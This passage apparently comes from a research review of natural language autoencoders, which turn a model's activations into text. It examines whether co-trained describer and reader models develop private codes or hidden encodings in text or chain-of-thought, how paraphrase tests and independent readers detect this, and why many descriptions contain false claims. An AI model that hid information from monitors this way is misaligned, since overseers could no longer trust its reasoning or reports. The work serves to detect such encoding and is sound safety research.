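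The researchers also compared which photographs each network represented as similar. After successful training on the original game, the sender's and receiver's similarity patterns had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but only 0.33 with those of the object-recognition network that supplied their input. In the few runs where communication failed, the sender and receiver correlated less with each other (0.39) and more with the input (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver). The successful networks represented a cabin in a field and a telephone as nearly identical, but two similar avocados as quite different.

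This shows that communication can succeed without ordinary meanings, even when the designers expect the task to encourage them. It provides little evidence about how often pairs that start with English abandon it, because these networks started without a language and exchanged one symbol at a time, and the receiver only had to choose between two images.

### False words that help the reader

Dingeto tested a pair that did start with English, in a setting where the truth of every claim was known. The target was a small language model trained on 120,000 stories, all from one template with five details to fill in: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The describer received an activation from a point between the third and fourth details. A language model processes text from left to right, so this activation couldn't contain the activity or the ending.

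The describer and the reader were both built from a language model with half a billion parameters. They were first trained on descriptions of whole stories, so the describer always mentioned all five details, including the two it had no information about. They were then trained on reconstruction, much like a natural language autoencoder.

Dingeto checked each detail against the story, then swapped it for another word of the same type to find out how much the reconstruction score fell. In one case the score was 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

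| Detail | In the story | In the description | Fall in score when the word is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The one true word hardly mattered to the reconstruction, but three of the false ones did. "Paint" mattered most, even though the activation couldn't contain information about any activity, so whatever the reader learned from the word had nothing to do with painting. The Alignment Research Center imagined a code that would work the same way, using details about the dark side of the moon.

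In all five standard runs, three with these stories and two with stories about a marketplace, the describer used false words that the reader relied on. For the details that carried codes, the share of words that affected the reconstruction was 0.30 to 0.80 higher than the share that were true. A simple classifier could read some marketplace details from the activation 55% to 72% of the time, but the describer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time, so information missing from the activation doesn't fully explain the false words.

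Dingeto then used an independent reader. For the details that carried codes, the reconstruction depended on 53% to 89% of the words with the original reader, but only 8% to 23% with the independent one.

A generally weaker independent reader probably doesn't explain this result. A reader that was worse at everything would also respond less to true words, but the influence of true words survived the change. Dingeto also ran the experiment on target models trained to keep some of the details easy to read, and no codes appeared. In those runs the two readers' scores differed by only about 0.003, compared with 0.17 to 0.38 in the standard runs. A generally weaker reader should have scored lower in both sets of runs.

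Unfamiliar phrasing could also have confused the independent reader. Dingeto therefore trained another reader on descriptions with different sentence patterns and a different order of details, keeping only the words for the details the same. The results stayed within about 0.05 across three runs. The true words that kept their influence may still mostly concern details that the activation held clearly. Comparing true and false words for the same kind of detail would remove this doubt.

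Dingeto found a similar pattern in Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. The reconstruction depended on up to 48% of the words the describer claimed were in the passage, but only 6% of the claimed words were actually there. This is weaker evidence of a code, because Dingeto measured the dependence only with the co-trained reader. If a passage is about a hospital, "doctor" could help any English-speaking reader, even if the word never appears.

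### Would longer training produce codes in larger systems?

Anthropic's method shares the main features that led to a code in CycleGAN, including a co-trained reader and a penalty for unusual wording rather than for false claims. Yet the released systems show little sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the descriptions did little damage to reconstruction, although some early runs without a warm start produced garbled text. When Dingeto altered specific claims in descriptions from a released system for Qwen2.5-7B, the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower limit, and a test that changes one claim at a time could miss a code spread thinly over many words.

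The larger systems need a code less than Dingeto's toy describer did. The toy could vary only five words, so each had to carry a lot of information, whereas a description of several hundred tokens can convey the general subject in plain English. The warm start also made the toy include two details it had no information about, which left those words free for other uses.

Codes are also harder to discover in text. In CycleGAN, training works backwards from the reader's error and calculates how every pixel of the map should change. A verbalizer gets only one score for a whole description, so it has to find a code by trial and error. *Some negative steganography results* describes two experiments that give some evidence that reinforcement learning has trouble teaching language models to pass even one hidden bit, but says a better training setup would very likely succeed. Dingeto's describer also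 learned from scores for whole descriptions but still developed codes, so this obstacle doesn't reliably prevent them.

Zhang and Turner's system with the implausible warm start is a good candidate for a hidden code at a larger scale. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, reinforcement learning raised its FVE from 0.33 to 0.68 while almost all its claims remained implausible. The reader may have learned to interpret systematically false statements, but it may also have relied on a few true fragments, since the false warm-start descriptions nearly always quoted the end of the passage correctly. With an independent reader, the score should stay high if true fragments carry the information and drop sharply if a hidden code does.

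The same comparison could settle whether longer training produces codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code, so other researchers could keep doubling the length of training, saving a copy of the verbalizer each time. They would test each copy with its co-trained reconstructor and with an independent reconstructor trained only on ordinary descriptions. Suppose the FVE with the co-trained reconstructor rises from 0.70 to 0.80. If it also rises from 0.60 to 0.70 with the independent one, the descriptions convey more in ordinary English. If it stays at 0.60, the whole gain depends on something that only the co-trained reconstructor can use.

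A difference between the co-trained reader and an independent reader need not come from a private code, because the writing also gets worse over training, and clumsy but honest text could confuse a new reader. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would also need to swap individual claims. A growing private code would make the co-trained reader depend more and more on false claims that the independent reader ignores, while clumsy writing would weaken the independent reader's response to true claims too. They should also deliberately train one verbalizer to use a known code. If the test missed that code, finding nothing in the other verbalizers would be very weak evidence that they had no code.

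## Whether rewording the description exposes hidden encodings

Having another model reword the description takes less time and computing power than training an independent reader. The original reader then tries to rebuild the source from the new version. If it was relying on the description's ordinary meaning, a faithful rewording should work about as well. A sharp fall in the score suggests that the reader was relying on something in the wording. Adding faint noise to CycleGAN's maps similarly showed that its reader needed more than the visible map.

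This is a *paraphrase test*, and running one doesn't require knowing what a code would look like. If the weather describer used a quirk of phrasing to signal whether "wet" meant rain or snow, a rewriter unaware of it would probably remove it, and the reader would have to guess.

The size of the fall means little without a scale. One natural choice is to compare it with the fall from substituting a description of something else:

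damage = (original score − score after rewording) ÷ (original score − score with an unrelated description)

Suppose the FVE is 0.70 with the original description, 0.66 after rewording, and −0.10 with a description of another activation. The original description then contributes 0.80, and rewording loses 0.04 of that, so the damage is 5%. If the unrelated description had given an FVE of 0.62, the original would have contributed only 0.08, and the same loss of 0.04 would be 50% damage.

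Rewording also damages descriptions that contain no hidden code, because rewriters make mistakes and drop shades of meaning. A 5% loss is therefore a sign of a code only if descriptions without one lose clearly less when the same rewriter rewords them.

### Rewording a model's written reasoning

Researchers first used paraphrase tests on *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers a question. In these tests, the same model writes and reads the reasoning, and nobody reconstructs a source from it. The tests measure only whether the model still answers correctly after the reasoning is reworded. They can therefore show that the reasoning affects the answer through its meaning, but not that it accurately describes how the model reached the answer.

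*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A second model reworded the opening sentences of the reasoning without seeing the question, so that it couldn't add information that helped with the answer. The first model then continued from the new opening. The researchers reworded only the opening because the model's answer nearly always appears near the end, and a rewording of the whole text would have repeated it.

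Accuracy after rewording closely matched the original accuracy on almost all the tasks, however many sentences the second model had reworded. But reasoning had raised accuracy by more than five percentage points only on algebra problems, from 28% to 43%, so on the other tasks there was little gain for rewording to remove. On the easier of two sets of school science questions, the gain was less than one percentage point, and a hidden code responsible for half of it would have been almost impossible to detect. The result is also mostly of historical interest now, because the model usually wrote about four sentences and had no special training in long reasoning.

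Later models learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever leads to correct answers and might therefore reward hidden encodings. Fabien Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, tested an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He couldn't easily reword the model's reasoning as it wrote, because asking it to divide its thoughts into marked blocks cut its accuracy on mathematics problems by 7%, even without any rewording.

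Roger used training instead. He had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword 10,000 pieces of the model's reasoning that led to correct answers. He then trained one copy of the base model (the model before its reasoning training) on the originals and another on the reworded versions. If the originals had depended on a code in the wording, the second copy should have done worse. On 1,500 attempts at mathematics problems, the two copies did almost equally well.

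In reply to a reader, Roger estimated how much a code could have contributed. The rewording had visibly standardised the text, so he assumed that it had broken at least a fifth of any link between the wording and the answers. A code would then have contributed at most five times the observed gap, or about 7 percentage points. Reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points, so on this estimate a code accounted for less than 14% of its benefit. Roger calls this a rough sketch, and the result depends heavily on his assumption. If the rewording had broken only a twentieth of the link, a code could have contributed up to about 28 points.

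Roger also deleted words at random before training a weaker model. Deleting 5% of the words did slight harm and deleting 20% did much more, but the harm was about the same whether or not Claude had reworded the text first. If the original text had contained a fragile code, deletions should have done more harm to it than to the reworded text. He considers this result ambiguous because the weaker model also had trouble learning from damaged text.

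One of his published examples shows how little the test depends on whether the text is true. The model had correctly calculated that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and then started to double-check. At that point the reworded version reads "This is wrong", which is false. Training on text like this still produced a model that solved problems about as well.

Anthropic has continued to use the method. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a section on ruling out encoded content in the model's reasoning. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, training on reworded reasoning again did not reduce performance.

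Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, explain why this kind of result is hard to interpret. The two copies could do equally well even though the first model had been using a code, either because the code survived the rewording or because the copy trained on the original text never learned to use it. A gap between them would also be ambiguous, because the rewriter might have left out honest steps or produced text that is harder to learn from.

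### Rewording descriptions of activations

In a natural language autoencoder, the reconstructor trains together with the verbalizer, so if the two share a hidden code, the reconstructor can already decode it. Researchers can therefore reword a description and measure the effect on reconstruction without any further training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that shuffling a description's passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly. These drops did not grow over training, although they should have if the pair had been gradually developing a code in the wording.

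The French result is the most informative of the three because translation replaces nearly every word and much of the grammar. The result makes a code in English spelling, punctuation or sentence structure very unlikely. It is weaker evidence against a code that swaps the meanings of words. A reader that had learned to draw a sun for "foggy" might also draw one for the French "brumeux", since language models tend to represent translations of a word in similar ways.

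Shortening the whole description to two or three sentences also reduced the FVE substantially, as did making it more coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other. The drop in FVE may have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count these drops as clear evidence of a code, because both changes remove information and should make reconstruction harder even if the description contains no code.

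This explanation is convincing for the summaries, since three sentences would be expected to carry less than five passages. The coherence result is more puzzling. If a text is described as a private letter in one passage and a newspaper report in another, at least one description is wrong. Yet removing such contradictions made the reconstruction worse, so the reader may have been getting something useful from false claims.

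Hidden encoding may not be the explanation. Conflicting claims may reflect the verbalizer's uncertainty, and an activation that partly resembles those of letters and partly those of news reports might be easiest to reconstruct from a description that mentions both. The rewriter may also have deleted the true claim and kept the false one. As a control, the researchers could delete the same number of words from claims in each description that don't conflict with anything. If that hurt the reconstruction just as much, the contradictions would have no special importance.

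Contradictory and badly written descriptions may also come partly from the training set-up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues based the verbalizer's reward on the logarithm of the reconstruction error. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower, but at the same FVE the descriptions were substantially better written and more coherent. So at least some of the incoherence in the published systems' descriptions isn't necessary for good reconstruction.

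### A rewriter from outside the pair

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Kevin Denamganaï ran a more detailed test on a publicly released system for Qwen2.5-7B. He had found that its reconstructor could barely distinguish a true description from a slightly false one, and he wanted to know whether unfamiliar wording was the cause. An outside model had written the false versions, so the reconstructor might have scored them badly because their wording was unfamiliar, not because they were false.

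He took activations from 60 conversations and asked a model that had never trained with the pair to reword each description while preserving every claim. A light rewording changed only the vocabulary, and a heavy one also changed the structure. He measured damage as the angle between the reconstructions from the original and reworded descriptions, divided by the angle between the original reconstruction and one from another activation's description. This differs slightly from the loss in score defined above, because a reconstruction can move without getting worse, but the scale works the same way.

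Denamganaï predicted that the rewording would do substantial damage, but the median damage was only 2.1%. The reworded and original descriptions both identified the right activation among 40 candidates 91.7% of the time. Unfamiliar wording was therefore not the main reason the reconstructor had trouble with false descriptions.

Shuffling the words of a description did more damage, at 15.2%. Denamganaï concludes that any convention the pair shares concerns word order more than word choice. But shuffling would also damage a description that used no private convention, because word order affects meaning in ordinary English. "The user asks the lawyer" doesn't mean "the lawyer asks the user". The 15.2% therefore isn't evidence of a private convention. It is surprisingly small, which suggests that the reconstructor gets most of its information from which words appear, regardless of order.

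This makes the 2.1% slightly less reassuring. If the reader mostly responds to individual words, a rewording that keeps most of them will do little damage to the reconstruction, whether or not some of those words carry a code. In one of Denamganaï's examples, the light rewording changed only four words. His procedure also restored quotations to their original wording. According to Denamganaï, Audrey Anurin found that descriptions from released systems rely heavily on invented quotations, so the rewording may have left the most suspect part of the text unchanged.

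Two of his other results suggest that wording matters a little. About one rewrite in twenty caused more than 25% damage, even though a language model had judged the meaning unchanged. Reading these rewrites doesn't reveal why, so a person could not have predicted which descriptions would fail.

In the other comparison, Denamganaï replaced words in the descriptions with the verbalizer's own next-best choices. For the same amount of change, the outside model's wording did an average of 7.3 percentage points more damage than these replacements. With an ordinary English reader, we would expect the opposite, because the verbalizer's alternatives could change the meaning while the outside model was supposed to preserve it. The difference is the study's best sign of a habit the pair shares, but it is uncertain. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 24 comparisons, and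 a few badly affected descriptions may account for much of the average.

The rewriter, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, shares its early training with the verbalizer and is also the model whose activations the system describes. If all three models inherited the same odd associations between words, the rewriter could have preserved them unnoticed. Roger's study has a similar weakness, because his rewriter, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is an older model related to the one he tested. Roger doubts that it could have recognised and kept a newer model's code, but he would like to see results with other rewriters.

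### What can survive a rewording

A paraphrase test cannot show that a description is true, because a good rewriter preserves false claims along with true ones. For example, the description of the rhyming couplet about the carrot mentions a "Foolish poetry!" header that the prompt did not contain. A French translation would mention the same header, which would presumably help the reconstructor as much or as little as it did in English.

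Rewording can also miss some hidden encodings. In Dingeto's experiment, the describer wrote "paint" in place of the true activity, and the reader used the word to recover something unrelated to painting. A rewriter might change "paint" to "make a picture", but the reader could well respond the same way because the meaning is nearly the same. The information is in which false claim the describer chose, and an accurate rewording preserves that claim. Roger calls the equivalent in written reasoning "semantic" encoding. He accepts that rewording would not remove it, though he guesses that current models use it as little as they use encodings that depend on wording.

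Even a code in the wording can survive if the rewriter is too consistent. If it always replaces "happy" with "glad" and "content" with "satisfied", the choice between "glad" and "satisfied" still encodes whatever the choice between "happy" and "content" did. Roger tried to prevent this with a rewriter that chose its words partly at random and followed rules to standardise the style. Each measure helps, because random choice breaks the link between old and new wording, and a standard style replaces several old wordings with the same new one.

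However, a rewriter that changes more of a text is also more likely to lose honest content. Anwar and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a rewriter to make a text more useful to a reader who didn't know the code, and to leave the original reader's answers unchanged. On a simple puzzle where the researchers knew the text contained a code, this rewriter almost eliminated the difference between the two readers. A similar rewriter trained without the first goal did not. Instructing a rewriter to preserve the meaning may therefore not be enough when there is a code to remove.

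### Why two copies of one model are a special case

The reconstructor and the verbalizer start as copies of the same model, and copies can affect each other through text in unexpected ways. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another model with the same origin through data unrelated to the trait.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a typical case. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that its favourite colour is emerald and ask it to write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trains on the numbers without receiving the instruction. The student then becomes more likely to say emerald when asked for its favourite colour. Sometimes a related answer becomes more likely instead, so a test for only the original trait can miss the effect.

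A person inspecting the numbers would find nothing about colours. If a model that shares an origin with the writer can learn from features of a text that mean nothing to people, then text that looks ordinary to us may give the reconstructor more information than it gives any other reader. Like the student, the reconstructor also trains on another model's output, in this case the verbalizer's.

Subliminal learning is only partly comparable to a code for activations. It changes a model's general tendencies after training on many examples, while a code for activations would have to convey something different in each description, which is much harder. Subliminal learning shows that two copies of a model may share a channel that outsiders don't have, but it doesn't show that natural language autoencoders use one.

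Later work suggests that an accurate rewording doesn't always close such a channel. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased existing text instead of writing numbers, and the student still picked up traits from the paraphrases. Two of the five traits passed strongly, two weakly and one not at all. The researchers screened the paraphrases with automatic checks and inspected flagged samples by hand, but they didn't have people verify that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so slight differences in meaning could explain part of the effect.

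In this experiment, the model with the trait did the rewording. The result shows that a rewriter can add its own signals while keeping the meaning, at least when it shares an origin with the student, as here, where both were GPT-4.1 nano. This is a good reason to choose a rewriter from an unrelated model family for a paraphrase test. The result doesn't show that a signal in the original text can survive when an unrelated model without the trait rewords it.

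### Combining a rewording with a second reader

Anwar and colleagues propose comparing readers instead of texts. They measure how much a text helps the reader it was written for and how much it helps an independent reader of similar ability, then calculate the share of the benefit that only the first reader gets:

private share = 1 − (independent reader's gain ÷ intended reader's gain)

When they trained models to use known codewords, the private share was 0.92 for a reader that didn't know the codewords and about 0 for one that did. A small private share doesn't guarantee that people can read everything in the text. In another of their experiments, a text conveyed information only through hints, and the private share was zero because any capable language model could pick them up.

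For a natural language autoencoder, using both tests together would separate cases that neither can separate alone:

| What carries the information | Damage from rewording, with the co-trained reader | Private share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | Small | Small |
| Particular wording | Large | Large |
| The choice of false claims | Small | Large |

Suppose the FVE is 0.70 with the co-trained reconstructor and 0.50 with an independent one. If an unrelated model rewords the descriptions and the co-trained score falls to 0.52, most of the private information was in the wording. If the score stays at 0.68, the information is in something the rewording preserved, such as the choice of claims, and researchers would have to swap individual claims to find it.

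An existing result suggests a gap of this size. Denamganaï reports that Anurin gave one model's descriptions to another model's reconstructor. The descriptions remained usable, but the loss was equivalent to about 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. For a system that had risen from 0.38 to 0.71, this would be a drop of 0.07 to 0.20. Private conventions could explain such a loss, but so could a difference in style from the descriptions the second reconstructor usually receives.

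To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need an independent reconstructor for the same target model, trained on honest descriptions in the verbalizer's style. They should use several rewriters from unrelated families, have them reword the quotations too, and put Claude's warm-start summaries through the same process to measure how much honest text loses. They should also test two verbalizers with known codes, one that hides its code in its wording and one that hides it in its choice of false claims. Rewording should do a lot of damage to the first and very little to the second, but both should show a large private share.

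## Whether better reconstruction brings truer claims

A description's claims can be false even when it contains no code. The describer and the reader may both take "nurse" to mean a nurse, but the describer may use the word about a letter from a teacher. To count such errors, researchers split descriptions into individual claims and have a language model check each one against the passage that the target model was reading. They therefore treat the input text as "the source" and count a claim as true if the text supports it, regardless of what the activation contains.

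Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the checkable claims and sorted them by specificity into themes ("records of the Joseon dynasty"), named entities (a Korean historical figure called Jungjong), and details such as quotations. According to Zhang and Turner, who later trained their own systems, 64% of the claims about themes were right, compared with 28% for entities and 24% for details. The false claims were usually still related to the passage. Haiku sometimes misclassified claims, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap between themes and the other two categories.

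Descriptions of smaller models do worse. Gert Lek and colleagues, in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four systems that Anthropic released for open models and retrained others with the same recipe. The table combines some of their results with the other counts:

| Model described | Who trained the system | Judge | Claims the judge accepted |
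|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% of themes, 28% of entities, 24% of details |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Anthropic | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Anthropic | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Anthropic | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anthropic | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lek and colleagues | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16% |
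| Qwen2.5-7B | Zhang and Turner | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |

The percentages depend heavily on the texts and the rules for judging. Dingeto put the share of false claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B system at about 75%, whereas Lek and colleagues' judge rejected 93%. Their judge rejected any claim that the passage didn't support, even if the passage didn't contradict it. But in every count, most of the specific claims were false. When Dingeto had a judge pick the most truthful of five descriptions of the same activation, the share of false claims fell only from 75% to 69%, so bad luck in sampling doesn't explain the high share.

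### Truth over the course of training

If reconstruction rewarded true claims, claims should become more accurate as the FVE rises. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. They take this as a sign that the training probably doesn't directly encourage false claims, but it doesn't seem to discourage them either. In Zhang and Turner's ordinary system, plausible claims became much rarer.

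Lek and colleagues also found a decline, using three judges to separate qualities that a single rating would mix together. All three were the same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with access to different material:

- The *utility judge* got the description without the passage and answered questions about the passage, such as its topic or which of ten continuations was the real one.
- The *source-support judge* got both the passage and the description, and marked each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. It skipped predictions about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation.
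- The *writing judge* got only the description and counted unclear wording, contradictions and needless repetition.

The researchers retrained systems for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B and applied the judges throughout training. As the FVE rose, so did the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects. The researchers combined these two measures into an index:

index = ½ × (share of unsupported claims ÷ share at the start + writing defects ÷ defects at the start)

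The index's correlation with the FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. These correlations are weaker evidence about truth than they appear. Suppose the share of unsupported claims rises from 74% to 84% and writing defects rise from 0.7 to 1.5 per description, which is about what the researchers report. The index then rises from 1 to 1.64, and nearly nine-tenths of the increase comes from the writing defects. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will also correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other. The separate measurements are more informative, and they show unsupported claims becoming more common, by up to about 11 percentage points.

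The descriptions became more useful over the same period. To test this, Lek and colleagues paired similar passages that gave different answers to the same question, just as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give different answers to "Who lent the book?" With no description, the utility judge performed at chance. With a description from just after the warm start, it typically gave the right answer a probability of 60% to 67%, depending on the target model. Later in training, that probability rose to between 68% and 82%. The descriptions must therefore have conveyed more about what set each passage apart, not just its general topic.

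Usefulness and error can rise together if descriptions become more specific. Suppose a description makes ten claims, five about themes and five about details, with the accuracy that Zhang and Turner quote for Opus 4.6. On average, 4.4 of the ten will be true. If training shifts the mix to two themes and eight details, only 3.2 will be true, even though neither kind of claim has become less accurate. But the average number of true details will rise from 1.2 to 1.9, so a reader could learn more from the description while being misled more often.

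A higher share of true claims is not always an improvement. When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer of them, apparently because they had become vaguer and more hedged. For example, the description of a passage promoting a university's Korean language programme became "academic event or presentation announcement".

The studies may disagree about the trend partly because they count different things. Zhang and Turner told their judge to score nonsensical claims as false, so worse writing would have lowered their plausibility figure even if the intelligible claims had stayed just as accurate. Lek and colleagues used a separate judge for writing, but their source-support judge counted every claim the passage didn't settle as unsupported. Bazzani and Mossing counted only claims that their judge could grade as correct or incorrect, and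 they report that all their measures improved in the first 100 rounds of training. Differences between the systems could also matter. The Opus 4.6 system describes a far more capable model and can write about 500 tokens, while the others stop at 150, and each group used a different language model to write the warm-start summaries.

To find out which differences matter, researchers could save copies of several verbalizers throughout training, have two judges mark the same claims from each copy, and report accuracy separately for themes, entities and details. If details became more common while each kind of claim stayed equally accurate, the descriptions would be getting more detailed without becoming less truthful. If accuracy fell within each kind, training would be making them less truthful.

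### What training removes and what it leaves

Zhang and Turner tested more directly whether reconstruction training removes false statements. They ran Anthropic's code on Qwen2.5-7B and changed only the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start.

In one experiment, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", after the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to end every description this way, but the sentence disappeared before round 100 of 780 rounds of reinforcement learning. In another experiment, Claude was asked to weave a love of Carthage into its summaries so that it would be hard to remove. One summary compared the momentum of an unfinished list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 rounds, 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 rounds, 0.6% did. At the end, 2 of 1,000 descriptions still mentioned Carthage,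 and neither expressed any affection for it.

These results support the defenders of reconstruction, who argue that useless additions waste space. They also show that a bias in Claude's guesses can disappear during training. But the sentence about Carthage was the same for every activation, so it couldn't help the reader tell one activation from another. It probably disappeared for that reason, not because it was out of place. A true sentence that never changed, such as "The model is processing text", should disappear too.

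Zhang and Turner's system with the implausible warm start learned from false statements that varied with the passage. Zhang and Turner told Claude to identify each passage's important features and then write something related but false. For an advertisement for a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The system still reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary one, but hardly any of its claims were plausible, even to a judge told to give partial credit generously. Training had removed mentions of Carthage almost completely, but it left most of these false statements in place or replaced them with other false ones.

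One possible explanation is that the reader relied on a few true fragments of the description, especially those about the passage's last word. Zhang and Turner cite earlier work in which a typical description had three paragraphs, the last of them about the final word. Deleting that paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while deleting both of the others barely affected it. Zhang and Turner also trained a system on warm-start summaries cut down to that last paragraph, and it still reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary system.

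Alternatively, the false statements may have followed a pattern that the reader could learn. One test passage was about exercise machines and broke off in the middle of the word "exercise". The system with the false start described it as about a book on designing exercise programmes. That description is false, but the reader can still infer from it that the subject is exercise.

Both explanations could be true. To compare them, researchers could delete the last paragraph from this system's descriptions and measure the FVE again. If little of it remained, the final word had carried most of the information. If much of it remained, the reader must have been getting something from the false paragraphs.

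If the final word matters so much that deleting the description's other paragraphs barely changes the reconstruction, a good score is almost no evidence that those paragraphs are right. People can read the passage's last word themselves, and they want the other paragraphs to learn how the model may have interpreted the passage.

### Can the score detect one false claim?

Even if improving the reconstruction score doesn't make descriptions truer on average, the score could still help people find false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and among false claims, deleting one related to the passage hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences held on average but were unreliable within single passages, so the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak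 check on individual claims.

Even the average difference may not be due to truth. True claims are more often about themes, and a theme probably affects the whole activation more than a detail does. Deleting "the text is about Korean history" would then harm reconstruction more than deleting an invented book title, even if truth itself had no effect. Comparing true details only with false details, and true themes only with false themes, would control for this.

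Repetition may be a better guide to whether a claim is true. The researchers also generated descriptions for each of the last ten tokens of a passage, and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they appeared in earlier ones. But themes recur more than details, which could also partly explain this result. A model's own mistake can also persist from word to word, as when Opus 4.6 represented a user as Russian well before it answered in Russian.

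Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from the released Qwen2.5-7B system by replacing each with a false alternative instead of deleting it. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, changed one claim at a time and left the rest of the description alone. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, reconstruction from the original descriptions scored 0.84. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.02 for only 4.2% of claims, by more than 0.05 for 2.1%, and by more than 0.10 for 1.6%.

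The results of a test like this depend heavily on the quality of the edits. Another language model that Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68% of the time, compared with 99% for Gemma. Most of its faulty edits also rewrote nearby text, which made the reconstruction seem about seven times as dependent on the claims as it was.

The figure of about 2% is a lower bound because the test often misses real dependence. In a control, it detected only 28% of the topics that the activations were known to encode. If it were equally insensitive to specific claims, the true share would be nearer 7% or 8%, but this correction is rough because topics and details may differ. A description may also state the same thing twice, so that when one mention is changed, the reader can still use the other.

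Masking or shuffling many words at once had a much larger effect. Descriptions kept 89% of their score after paraphrasing but only 4% after Dingeto masked all the content words, such as nouns and verbs. The reader depends on the content words collectively but rarely on any particular claim. Shuffling the words left 37% of the score. That loss is far greater than the 15% damage Denamganaï measured with a different method, so word order may matter more than that result suggested.

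Denamganaï used reconstruction to choose among several candidate descriptions of one activation. The reader rebuilt an activation from each description, and the chosen candidate was the one whose reconstruction was closest in direction to the real activation. The conditions were favourable, because the reader had been trained with the verbalizer and the comparison used the real activation, which a human auditor could not interpret.

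In the easy line-ups, the original description was compared with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. It won all 320 comparisons across 40 conversations. In the hard line-ups, it was compared with *rival accounts*, copies of itself in which another language model had made one claim false. For example, one original described a user asking about trademark compliance, and its rival changed only "trademark" to "copyright". The original won 60.2% of the time against these rivals, where chance is 50%. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations, and the 95% interval ran from 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with chance.

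The reader showed some sign of responding to falsity. Denamganaï also replaced single words mechanically, using six methods that didn't guarantee a false claim, and the original beat these copies between 48% and 51% of the time, which is about chance. But the response was tiny. Making one claim false increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

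These line-ups could make the reader look worse than it is. Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true, but other researchers found that most claims from this system are false. If the original wrongly says "trademark" and the rival wrongly says "copyright", the reader has no true claim to prefer. Suppose only one in five claims was true before it was altered. A reader that always recognised the true ones and guessed on the rest would win 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60% of comparisons, almost exactly the observed figure. The tiny angles make such a perfect reader unlikely, but the overall percentage can't rule it out. Using only claims that a judge has first confirmed against the conversation would solve this.

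The deletion, replacement and line-up tests are good evidence that an auditor can't use the ordinary reconstruction score to decide which claims to trust. The evidence is strongest for the released Qwen2.5-7B system, because both Dingeto and Denamganaï studied it. But that system is one of the least accurate in the table, and nobody has reported the same tests on a system for a model as capable as Opus 4.6.

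### False of the text or false of the activation

All these studies of released systems check claims against the text, but a natural language autoencoder is supposed to describe an activation. A claim may be false of the text for at least three reasons, which have different implications for reconstruction.

The activation may not contain the detail. Dingeto trained simple classifiers on the activations. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, they scored about 6% on specific facts from the text and about 18% on its general meaning. For 316 false claims, Dingeto also applied the model's output layer to the activation and checked whether the correct word ranked among the 50 most likely. It did for 0.6% of the claims at the layer the verbalizer reads and for 10% at a much later layer. Most of the missing details were therefore hard to find at either layer, although a simple classifier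 can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

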